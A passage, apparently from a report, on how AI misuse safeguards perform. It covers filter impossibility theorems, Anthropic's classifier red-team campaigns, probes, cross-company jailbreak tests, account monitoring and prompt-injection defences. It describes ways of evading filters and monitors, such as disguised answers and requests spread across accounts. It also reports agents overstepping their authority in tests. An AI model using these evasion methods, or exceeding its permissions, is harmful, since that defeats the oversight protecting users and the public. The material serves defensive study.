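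Their other theorem does cover texts of limited length. A user can ask a model to disguise its answer in some reversible way. If the filter must block every text that could be a forbidden answer in disguise, it has to block everything, because any text could be one. The theorem assumes that the model carries out the disguise accurately and that the user can reverse it. Few companies need a filter that strict, and one that misses some disguised answers may still be worth having. A service that returns only answers from an approved list avoids the problem, but it would be of limited use.

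Glukhov and colleagues also point out that, without disguising anything, a user can request harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful. A filter that judges each conversation alone may miss this. They conclude that providers should treat misuse as a security problem and use access controls and user monitoring, so their argument supports other mitigations as well as counting against filters.

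*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses a cryptographic tool called a time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can create quickly but nobody can open without a long computation. The paper proves that, if such puzzles exist, it is possible to construct a language model and a supply of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. The model has time to open the puzzle and follow the hidden instruction, but the filter does not. A related theorem covers output filters, including ones that run for longer than the model, but in that case whether an answer is harmful depends on a standard that the filter cannot access.

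The theorem about prompts proves that such a model exists, but not that any company's model is like that. Ball and colleagues concede that the construction is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. They cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency platform that took more than $60 million through a flaw once regarded as a curiosity. The warning is fair, but it doesn't include an estimate of how often such failures would occur.

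The theorem also leaves defenders several options. It covers only filters outside the model, so it doesn't rule out a probe that reads the model's internal activity. It also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with an equally capable and trustworthy filter could use that instead of the model, but a company might accept a slow filter for a few dangerous subjects. Finally, a time-lock puzzle can be solved given enough time, so an investigator can in principle solve it later from the logs. The paper has stronger versions of the theorem without this loophole, in which the model cooperates with the attacker through cryptographic keys.

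The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the broadest claim, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. It announced this result in June 2026 in *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model*. The proof, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, appears in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) and extends Kurt Gödel's theorem that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

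The proof is weaker support for that claim than the announcement suggests. It concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n". For large enough n, a fixed checker can't prove any such statement, even though infinitely many are true. If it could, a short program could search through the proofs, find the prompt and output it, which would contradict the statement. This limits what can be proved about how far a prompt can be compressed, but a filter can recognise a request for bomb-making instructions without such a proof. A finite filter that rejects every prompt stops every attack, so any theorem that rules out robust filters must also require the filter to let useful requests through. Vassilev's proof doesn't use this requirement.

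Vassilev's informal argument is more convincing. Language offers endless ways to hide an intention, and a modern model can accept far too many different prompts to test them all. His advice doesn't depend on the theorem either. NIST recommends constant red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail, along with regular updates and preparations to limit the damage from a successful attack. Vassilev aims to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have, which is the logic of the 50 accounts. He also notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to write a successful prompt.

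*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) gives an impossibility theorem for gatekeepers of AI agents. The theorem is about certifying every safe program, so a gatekeeper that turns away some safe programs might still approve enough of them to be useful.

### What the proofs about hallucination rule out

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves the broadest result about hallucination. The proof uses a table with a row for every language model, a column for every question, and each model's answers in the cells. It defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model in the table is wrong at least once. A slightly stronger version makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions, whatever its design or training data.

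This argument relies on a truth constructed to contradict the models, and real facts about case law or chemistry weren't constructed that way. Xu and colleagues also state two exceptions that matter for mitigation. A model that never answers never hallucinates, and the theorem doesn't apply to a model that receives information about the truth from outside its training examples, for instance from a database. The theorem does imply that a model can't eliminate all its errors by checking itself, and that the same limit applies to a group of models, which counts as one large model. But this doesn't rule out reducing errors through self-checking or voting.

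In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) respond to Xu and colleagues' theorem by proving that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, given some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. They don't show that anyone has enough data. The two results are compatible because a model can fail on infinitely many questions that together make up a tiny share of what people ask. For example, a model that fails on every question longer than a million pages fails on infinitely many questions, but nobody would notice.

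Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, come closer to explaining the errors that users see. They proved an earlier form of the bound behind the birthday example, for arbitrary facts that no rule can predict. Their theorem concerns calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things occur, like those of a forecaster who is right to predict a 30% chance of rain on days when it rains 30% of the time. The share of facts that appear exactly once matters because it is a good estimate of how much the training text leaves out. A calibrated model has to assign about that much probability to statements it has never seen, and almost all plausible statements of this kind are false. Leaving out some small terms,

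$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\gtrsim\; \text{share of facts seen exactly once} - \text{miscalibration}$$

Because of the last term, later training can reduce hallucination by making the model less calibrated. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding from their result that hallucination is inevitable.

Their bound also gives no statistical reason for some of the most notorious errors, such as getting arithmetic wrong or inventing references to publications, since most publications appear many times in the training text. The fake case in the Avianca brief may well be one of these errors. Such errors could occur because a model is too small to store everything in its training text, which is why consulting a database can help even if the database contains nothing new. There is also no clear statistical reason why a model must misreport a document it has just been given, if a checker can compare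 the answer with the document.

Kalai and colleagues generalised this result in 2025. They compared writing a true statement with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. When plausible false statements far outnumber true ones and the model is calibrated, its error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in judging a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors. A model that misjudges 5% of such statements should produce errors at least about 10% of the time. They stress that this applies to models after their first stage of training. A system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

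That system would also be nearly useless for research, so the practical question is how sure a model should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in their instructions, give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability c then expects

$$c-(1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

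points from answering, which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

The choice of threshold can reverse a comparison between models. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon had almost the same net score on AA-Omniscience, which deducts one point for a wrong answer and so corresponds to a threshold of 50%. If the deduction were nine points, Fable would score −130 with its 68 right and 22 wrong answers out of a hundred, and Argon would score about 30 with its 48 right and 2 wrong. Neither model was told of such a penalty when it took the test, and Fable might have declined more questions if it had been. A model with access to a search engine still needs a threshold, because the search may find nothing conclusive.

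## Red-team experiments on input and output filters

A filter scores each request or answer for how harmful it looks and blocks those that reach a threshold the company sets. A lower threshold stops more attackers but also blocks more legitimate requests, such as chemistry students' questions.

### How a filter is built

Anthropic has published the most detail about its filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. It starts from a "constitution", a written list of content to allow and to block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes examples of both allowed and forbidden requests and answers. Other programs translate these examples, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so the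 filter learns to recognise the same request in different forms. Anthropic adds harmless material from contractors and trains a language model to tell harmful content from harmless content. When a new threat appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

The first version used an input classifier and an output classifier. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful. Anthropic tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false refusals. One limit allowed at most an extra 0.5% of refusals on longer conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs.

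Without such a limit, a defence can score well on safety but refuse too many harmless requests to be useful. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven defences on six small open models. The most effective, Self-Defend, makes a model examine a request before answering it. On Google's Gemma, it cut the share of unsafe requests that the model accepted from 11% to zero, but the model then refused more than half of a set of harmless requests. Those requests deliberately contained alarming words, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces an index that scores models on both answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones.

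### The first study and the public challenge

Anthropic's first study, from January 2025, tested two different systems, and the best-known results do not all belong to the same one.

The first system was a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get the system to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. None of the 113 reported attempts got answers to all ten questions, though nine got answers to more than six. One attempt seemed to succeed, but it had exploited a software bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged the response.

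The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was not a usable product.

Anthropic replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts and found that nearly all the protection against them came from the input and output classifiers rather than the model itself. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts. This rate was probably low because attackers had often changed the question to get it past the filter. Refusal training lowered the rate to 14%, adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%.

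The most successful red-teamer got fully detailed answers to only six of the ten questions. Anthropic used this to estimate how much the filters would hinder someone attempting a long technical process. If each step has a 60% chance of a detailed answer, and partial answers are useless, the chance of getting through ten steps is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent, which they would not be if the attacker had a universal jailbreak, since it would work on nearly all of them.

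Anthropic designed the second system for practical use, with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content, and rules covering only chemical weapons. The bounty hunters had not attacked this system, but in an automated test, 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, which is too few to rule out chance. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

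In February 2025, Anthropic challenged the public to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic accepted as universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

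The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone building a weapon would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could repair them or investigate users who kept triggering them. But a determined attacker would have more than a week.

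### Reading the answer together with the request

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, describes two ways around the paired classifiers that Anthropic found in later tests. An attacker could scatter a request through harmless-looking text, where the input classifier would miss it. The attacker could also have the model disguise its answer, so that it looked innocent to an output classifier that hadn't seen the request.

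These attacks make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. That gives some protection, since a less capable model is worse at teaching chemistry. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that a patient attacker could find one that reduces capability even less.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer as the model generates it, together with the request that prompted it. It replaced both earlier classifiers but took 50% more compute to run. Anthropic then put a classifier about a third of the size in front of it. This first stage screens all traffic and passes about 10% to the larger classifier. It can tolerate many false alarms because it escalates suspicious exchanges instead of refusing them. Together with newer models and better engineering, the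 two-stage design cut compute by a factor of 5.4. The first stage still accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it had to screen all the traffic.

### Probes inside the model

A linear probe makes the first stage almost free. As a language model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations, and the probe reuses them. At token t, the simplest version calculates

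$$p_t=\sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t+b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here ψ<sub>t</sub> is the list of activations at that token, W is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

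The probe needs little extra computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Anthropic estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Anthropic improved the simple version in two ways. During training, it averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word couldn't get a whole answer flagged. It also gave most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. The training labels apply only to whole exchanges, so without this weighting the probe would learn to flag the harmless opening of any conversation that later turns harmful. On stored jailbreaks, the probe with both changes let fewer attacks through than versions with one or neither.

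The probe also makes different mistakes from a separate classifier. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, although all of them were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with a classifier therefore stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. Knight and Leveson's student programs lacked this diversity. Anthropic chose the best weights for each combination on the same data it used to report the result, which inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and classifier.

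In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then uses a weighted sum of the two scores to determine whether to block.

### How much the small counts can show

Anthropic had people attack all four designs, this time with eight questions. It recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a single attack got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

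| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last design had about a quarter as many vulnerabilities per query as the first. Its single vulnerability took 30 hours to find, in a campaign of about 1,736 hours, and nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions.

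But one event is weak evidence. If every query had the same independent chance of revealing a vulnerability, one success in 198,000 would give a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about one in 8 million to one in 36,000. That range includes the first design's measured rate of one in 53,000. If the first and last designs were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the last one would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The corresponding probability for the first design and the exchange classifier is 25%. These data can't distinguish the two-stage design from the final one.

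Together, the three newer designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time, so reading the request and answer together probably helps.

Even this calculation is too simple, because the campaigns differed. For the last two designs, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants sample questions with marking schemes. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, so the newer designs are probably better than their counts suggest. But the designs also guarded different Claude models, and one skilled person can account for several discoveries, so the counts are noisier than the calculation allows for.

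The cost saving is much clearer. Running the final system costs less than a fortieth as much as running the single exchange classifier, and the tests showed no sign that it is easier to break.

### Whom the false refusals affect

In a December 2025 trial by Anthropic, the final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic, or 5,000 in ten million. Some of those flags may be correct, so 5,000 is the most it could wrongly block. If one request in 10,000 were harmful and the filter caught 95% of those, about 950 of the 5,000 flags would be correct and 4,050 would be mistakes. At its 44% refusal rate, the 2025 prototype would have refused 4.4 million.

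Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from its first study. That comparison probably overstates the progress, because the earlier figure came from a small sample and a different set of rules. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.073% for its own newer implementation of the old design. The two-stage system without a probe refused slightly less often than the final one, at 0.036%.

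These refusals are spread unevenly across users. The first study found a more noticeable increase in false refusals on chemistry questions, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Suppose that 1% of traffic concerns the relevant parts of chemistry and biology, and that all 5,000 refusals fall there. Scientists would then have 5% of their exchanges on these topics blocked, a hundred times the average rate. An AI agent making a hundred such exchanges during a project would almost certainly be blocked at least once. A forecast that relies on AI to speed up drug discovery should therefore use the refusal rate for these users instead of the average.

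A company can give trusted customers a less restricted model. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic privately offered selected organisations Claude Mythos, a version of Fable 5 without the safeguards. The company then has to judge correctly which customers to trust, as well as which requests to allow.

### Google's probes for Gemini

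Google reached a similar design for a harder subject. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests closely resemble those from people defending their own networks, so a filter can easily block legitimate requests.

The simplest probe from Kramár and colleagues averages the scores of all tokens in the request. This works on short prompts but can fail on long ones, where thousands of harmless lines dilute the scores of a few harmful ones. Training on long prompts would partly solve this, but at more than ten times the cost. They instead changed how the probe combines its scores, for instance by using only the highest-scoring tokens, which generalized better from short training examples to long prompts.

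The system also uses two thresholds. It lets a request through if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, treats it as an attack if the score is above the upper one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. The combination consulted the language model about 8% of the time and made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. A similar combination cost about a fiftieth as much as using the language model for every request.

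Google has put such probes into its public Gemini service. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. But the probes take little compute, and they catch attackers who don't try very hard, who may be most attackers.

### The same attacks on four companies

Companies usually test their own filters with their own questions, which makes their results hard to compare. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on models from four companies. The team, mostly at the research organisation FAR.AI, collected 67 jailbreak techniques, largely from public sources. They made 1,000 random combinations of these techniques, and an experienced red-teamer chose 500 more. They counted a combination as universal if it got usable help with at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five areas: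 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $14,000 or more for Fable 5 and Sol. That is a statistical lower bound for someone who already has FAR.AI's tools, so it is more useful for comparing models than for estimating the actual cost.

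The testers reached each model through its company's paid service, so they measured the whole system and can't tell how much of the protection came from filters. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol without its outside safeguards refused only 59% of a list of cybersecurity jailbreaks. Those attacks were different, but refusal training alone seems unlikely to explain Sol's clean record. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI.

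Newer models aren't automatically safer. Expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in every other area.

A zero in this test also does not rule out successful attacks. The techniques can form more than a hundred million combinations. If none of 1,000 random combinations work, up to 0.3% of all combinations could still work, which would be 300,000. The automatic grader also missed about 24% of the successful answers that human reviewers identified. If it missed the same share everywhere, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not be counted. The team also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which it expects to be most effective against the best-defended models.

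For misuse, the differences between companies matter more than the best score. If Claude refuses a request, the user can try Grok, so a strong filter at one company protects the public only to the extent that other available models are also guarded or are less capable. But a business that wants to protect its own assistant can choose the better-defended model.

### What an attacker has to spend

No one in Anthropic's bounty programme found a jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer all eight questions in the required detail. However, a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that better-equipped experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks of the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies similarly reports that his team, which has worked with most of the leading developers, broke the safeguards of every frontier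 model it tested, but that doing so had become much harder.

AI Safety Newsletter reports that the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic had fixed the problem and restored access by July 1, about two weeks before FAR.AI tested the model, so Fable 5's clean record on the leaderboard applies to the fixed version.

An attack's measured success rate depends as much on the definition of success as on the date. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards on chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are thousands of times higher than Anthropic's one in 198,000, but Anthropic counted only attacks that got answers to most of its questions, and its total included every failed experiment. Gray Swan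 draws its attacks from public red-teaming competitions. At Gray Swan's rates, repeated attempts would soon yield one harmful answer unless the model's developer limits or bans the account, but one answer is far from enough to build a weapon.

The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a common scale for such differences. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) explains that the scale rates a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use, much as security teams already rate software flaws. These ratings could be more useful to forecasters than a statement that a model is or isn't secure, because needing thirty hours of skilled work to find one vulnerability might deter a casual attacker but would hardly deter a government.

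Most of these experiments also cover only a narrow kind of misuse, in which a person asks a chatbot for dangerous knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks. A filter can learn to recognise such content because it is dangerous regardless of who asks for it. An email that tells an AI agent to forward a company's accounts to a new address contains no such content, so training a filter on text about nerve agents wouldn't teach it to block the email.

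## Monitoring, rate limits and restrictions on agents

A filter checks one exchange at a time, but an attacker's chance of eventual success also depends on how many attempts they can make and how long they can continue before somebody notices. Companies therefore record what users do, limit how much they can do, and close accounts that look dangerous. Agents need further restrictions because they act on emails and web pages that strangers wrote.

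### Logs and patterns across requests

Logs help a company detect attacks sooner and provide evidence for bans and for retraining filters, but they don't stop attacks by themselves. They are most useful when the company can tell which requests belong together. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't always do this, because some requests arrive from other companies' software without a lasting conversation identifier. Its monitor still checks each of these requests, but it can't link them into a sequence or pause the conversation automatically.

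Researchers were studying sequences of requests before chatbots became popular. Someone who attacks an image classifier without seeing its internals usually has to send it many slightly altered copies of one picture. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner kept a history of past queries to spot this pattern. They also described how an attacker could evade this defence by disguising the queries so that they no longer look alike.

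Monitoring a series of messages can also expose an attacker whose individual messages look nearly innocent. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of an attacker's messages and 0.5% of an ordinary user's, each independently. Blocking the flagged messages would still let 90% of the attacker's through. But if the company investigates every account that collects five flags in 100 messages, it will investigate about 98% of such attackers and fewer than two in 10,000 ordinary users.

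The same rule is much more likely to trigger investigations of honest people with unusual jobs. If the monitor flags 5% of a chemist's messages, the chemist has a 56% chance of being investigated. The rule also fails to catch an attacker who sends two messages from each of 50 accounts, because no account can collect five flags.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, which reduces the number of attempts an attacker gets before someone intervenes. In its later card for Astra, OpenAI notes that attackers can spread harmless-looking pieces, like those Glukhov and colleagues described, across multiple accounts and products as well as conversations.

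With Astra, OpenAI also began monitoring agents while they work for customers. The monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions, for instance by moving sensitive data without permission. It runs alongside the agent rather than approving each step in advance, so the agent may do harm before the monitor pauses it. A pause can still save most of a folder that an agent is deleting file by file, but it may come too late to stop a bank transfer, which takes only one step. OpenAI warns that monitoring may become less reliable as models grow more capable.

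### Rate limits, bans and identity checks

A rate limit reduces the number of attempts an attacker can make per day, but not the chance that each attempt succeeds. If the limit is 50 a day, an attacker who needs 1,000 attempts can still make them in 20 days, unless the provider bans the attacker or fixes the filter first.

Rate limits also suit chatbots better than agents. Few people send a chatbot hundreds of messages a day, but an agent doing legitimate work may call a model thousands of times, so a limit tight enough to hinder an attacker could stop that work too.

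A ban limits how many attempts an attacker can make from one account. OpenAI also has milder responses to a suspicious account, such as monitoring it more closely or removing certain capabilities. It can also switch Astra to a stricter setting that refuses most "dual-use" requests, which have both harmless and harmful purposes. This setting lowers each attempt's chance of success, and it restricts a wrongly suspected user less than a ban would. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can label each request with an identifier for the customer who made it, so OpenAI can act against one abusive customer without cutting off the whole product.

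Nobody outside these companies can say how well monitoring and usage restrictions work. *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking* (Correia, Achjian and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the established kinds of defence. Yet OpenAI's card for Astra, which has dozens of test results for the model and its filters, gives no figure for how much misuse the company's bans or identity checks prevent. The effect is hard to measure even for the companies themselves, because they can't count the attackers who gave up, and they recognise those who return under a new name only if their detection is good.

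Identity checks limit how many accounts an attacker can get. They also let a company keep a strict filter for the public and relax it for people it has vetted. OpenAI does this for cybersecurity through its Daybreak programme. Defenders often need a working demonstration that a software flaw is exploitable to decide which flaws to fix first. Astra completes 2.4% of tasks that require building one with the public safeguards on, and 92% with Daybreak Blue, an access level for verified defenders. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's own security, completion rises from 7.4% to 76.9%.

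The public safeguards thus block nearly all of this legitimate work, and vetting restores most of it. Vetted users still face limits. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completes only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests. In November 2026, OpenAI extended this approach with *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding and confirming exploitable flaws, offered through Daybreak. A similar programme for biology vets whole organisations and the purpose of their research.

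These completion rates measure how useful the access is to defenders, not how often attackers get it by lying on the application or stealing a verified account. OpenAI lists stolen accounts as a threat, and individual members must turn on extra account security before using Daybreak Blue.

### Repairing filters after an attack

Rapid response means finding new jailbreaks quickly and updating the filter to block them. It lowers the success rate of known attacks and their close variants, and it shortens the time each attack works. Suppose someone posts a jailbreak online, people use it 200 times a day, and it works half the time. It will produce 1,000 harmful answers if the company takes ten days to update the filter, but only 100 if the update takes one day.

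*Rapid Response* (2024) tested whether a filter can learn from only a few examples of an attack. The method that did well generates many variants of those examples, which the paper calls proliferation, and then retrains the filter. This substantially reduced the success of both similar and unfamiliar attacks, with a modest increase in false refusals. Proliferation mattered most for the unfamiliar attacks. The paper leaves real-time detection of jailbreaks to further research, which is a serious gap because a company can't repair a filter against an attack it hasn't noticed.

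Cisco, which sells protection for other companies' AI systems, has published an account of how it does this in practice. As Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, explain, a program gathers the past day's research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports every night. It gives each reported attack a priority score:

$$P=\frac{T+0.5\,M+S+0.5\,E}{3}$$

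Here T is the priority of the attack technique, M is the priority of the models it affects, S is the credibility of the source, and E is how easy the attack is to carry out. Human analysts review reports that score above a threshold.

An analyst can then write a signature, a rule that matches text characteristic of the attack. Cisco checks it against a collection of stored prompts to make sure it doesn't block legitimate ones, and releases it without retraining anything. A signature works well against an attack that people copy from a template but misses many rewordings. So another program applies the new technique to a large set of harmful requests to produce training data for the filter. The retrained filter recognises more variants, but it may also start blocking customer requests that the old version allowed. Cisco therefore tests each new version alongside the old one before switching.

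The scoring formula favours attacks that are easy and aimed at popular models, and the nightly search finds only attacks that somebody has written about. This approach is sensible for a company that, according to Swanda and colleagues, aims to stop attacks before they become widespread. It gives less protection against a skilled attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret and uses it sparingly.

The leading developers search for attacks before others publish them. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It also reproduces each reported jailbreak, repairs the safeguards, and tests them again. When OpenAI tried the previously reported cyber jailbreaks on Astra, none produced a working exploit that met its criteria. Its search for new techniques did find more jailbreaks that got help with developing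 exploits, and it then took measures against them. In the same round of testing, four outside companies found no jailbreaks that met the severity criteria. The repairs seem to hold against old attacks, but it is still possible to find new ones.

### Separating instructions from data

These measures help much less against prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim. A rate limit on each user doesn't stop an attacker from sending one malicious email to 10,000 users. If each user's agent had Astra's 0.21% chance of following the email's instructions, about 21 agents would follow them.

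Agents are vulnerable because a language model receives its user's request and the contents of an email as one stream of text, and nothing reliably marks which words it should follow as instructions. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) compares this with an old problem in databases. Early websites inserted the text from a visitor's form directly into a database command, so a visitor could type in a command of their own. Programmers solved this by fixing the command in advance and leaving placeholders for the visitor's text, which the database treats only as data.

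Researchers have tried to give language models a similar boundary. One approach trains the model to rank instructions by their source, so that the user's request outranks an email. Red Hat reports improvements of 10% to 63%, depending on the test, but even the best result was a success rate of about 95%. Another approach, called ASIDE, marks the data more directly. A model represents each token as a list of numbers e, and ASIDE multiplies that list by a fixed rotation R if the token belongs to data:

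$$e \;\to\; \begin{cases} e & \text{for an instruction} \\ Re & \text{for data} \end{cases} \qquad\text{with } R^{\top}R=I$$

A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the words in an email keep their relations to one another, but the model can distinguish them from instructions. The application selects which text to rotate based on where it came from. The model then needs extra training to use this difference. Both approaches are model-level fixes, and Red Hat considers ASIDE promising but imperfect.

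A system-level alternative keeps untrusted text away from any model that could do damage. In what Red Hat calls type-directed privilege separation, an unprivileged agent reads the text and fills in a form whose fields accept only certain types of entry, such as a date or a choice from a list. A privileged agent then sees only the completed form. A form for scheduling a meeting, for example, might hold a date, an hour and a name from the user's address book. An instruction to forward the company's accounts fits none of these fields, so it never reaches the agent that could carry it out, but an attacker can still supply a false date.

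This design eliminated some kinds of injection in benchmarks, and it doesn't depend on a model's judgement about whom to obey. But Red Hat notes that programmers have to build it specially for each application, and that agents sometimes perform worse because the form leaves out context. A form works for booking meetings but is much less suitable for reviewing scientific papers or answering a customer's complaint, where the agent needs the free text that the form excludes.

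### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Another precaution is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. This reduces the harm when an injection deceives the model, but doesn't make the deception less likely.

Red Hat describes a simple rule that it credits to the writer Tim Kellogg. An agent may do at most two of three things: read untrusted material, access sensitive systems, and change things or send data out. An agent that reads the web and the company's files but can't send or alter anything might be deceived, but it can't leak what it reads. An agent that reads those files and sends messages is also fairly safe if it never receives text from outsiders.

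The rule complicates forecasts, because some of the work they assume AI will do requires all three. An assistant that handles a company's correspondence has to read strangers' emails, look up customer records and send replies. The company could split the job among several agents or have a person approve each reply, but either change would sacrifice some of the speed or flexibility that made the assistant attractive.

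Permissions also become harder for an agent to track when it works for a long time. OpenAI tested its always-on agents, called dots and powered by Astra, on chains of tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without anyone saying so. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. There were no severe violations. Access that expires at the end of each task would probably prevent some of these violations, but agents would have to request permission more often.

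### Gray Swan's injection benchmark

The best outside evidence on injections comes from 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its public competitions. The attacks are designed to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or spend money without authorisation while they write code, use tools or operate a computer. OpenAI reports that the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over the scenarios, was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

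If every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, these figures would correspond to success rates of about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt. The average rates would be higher if the successes were concentrated in a few weak scenarios.

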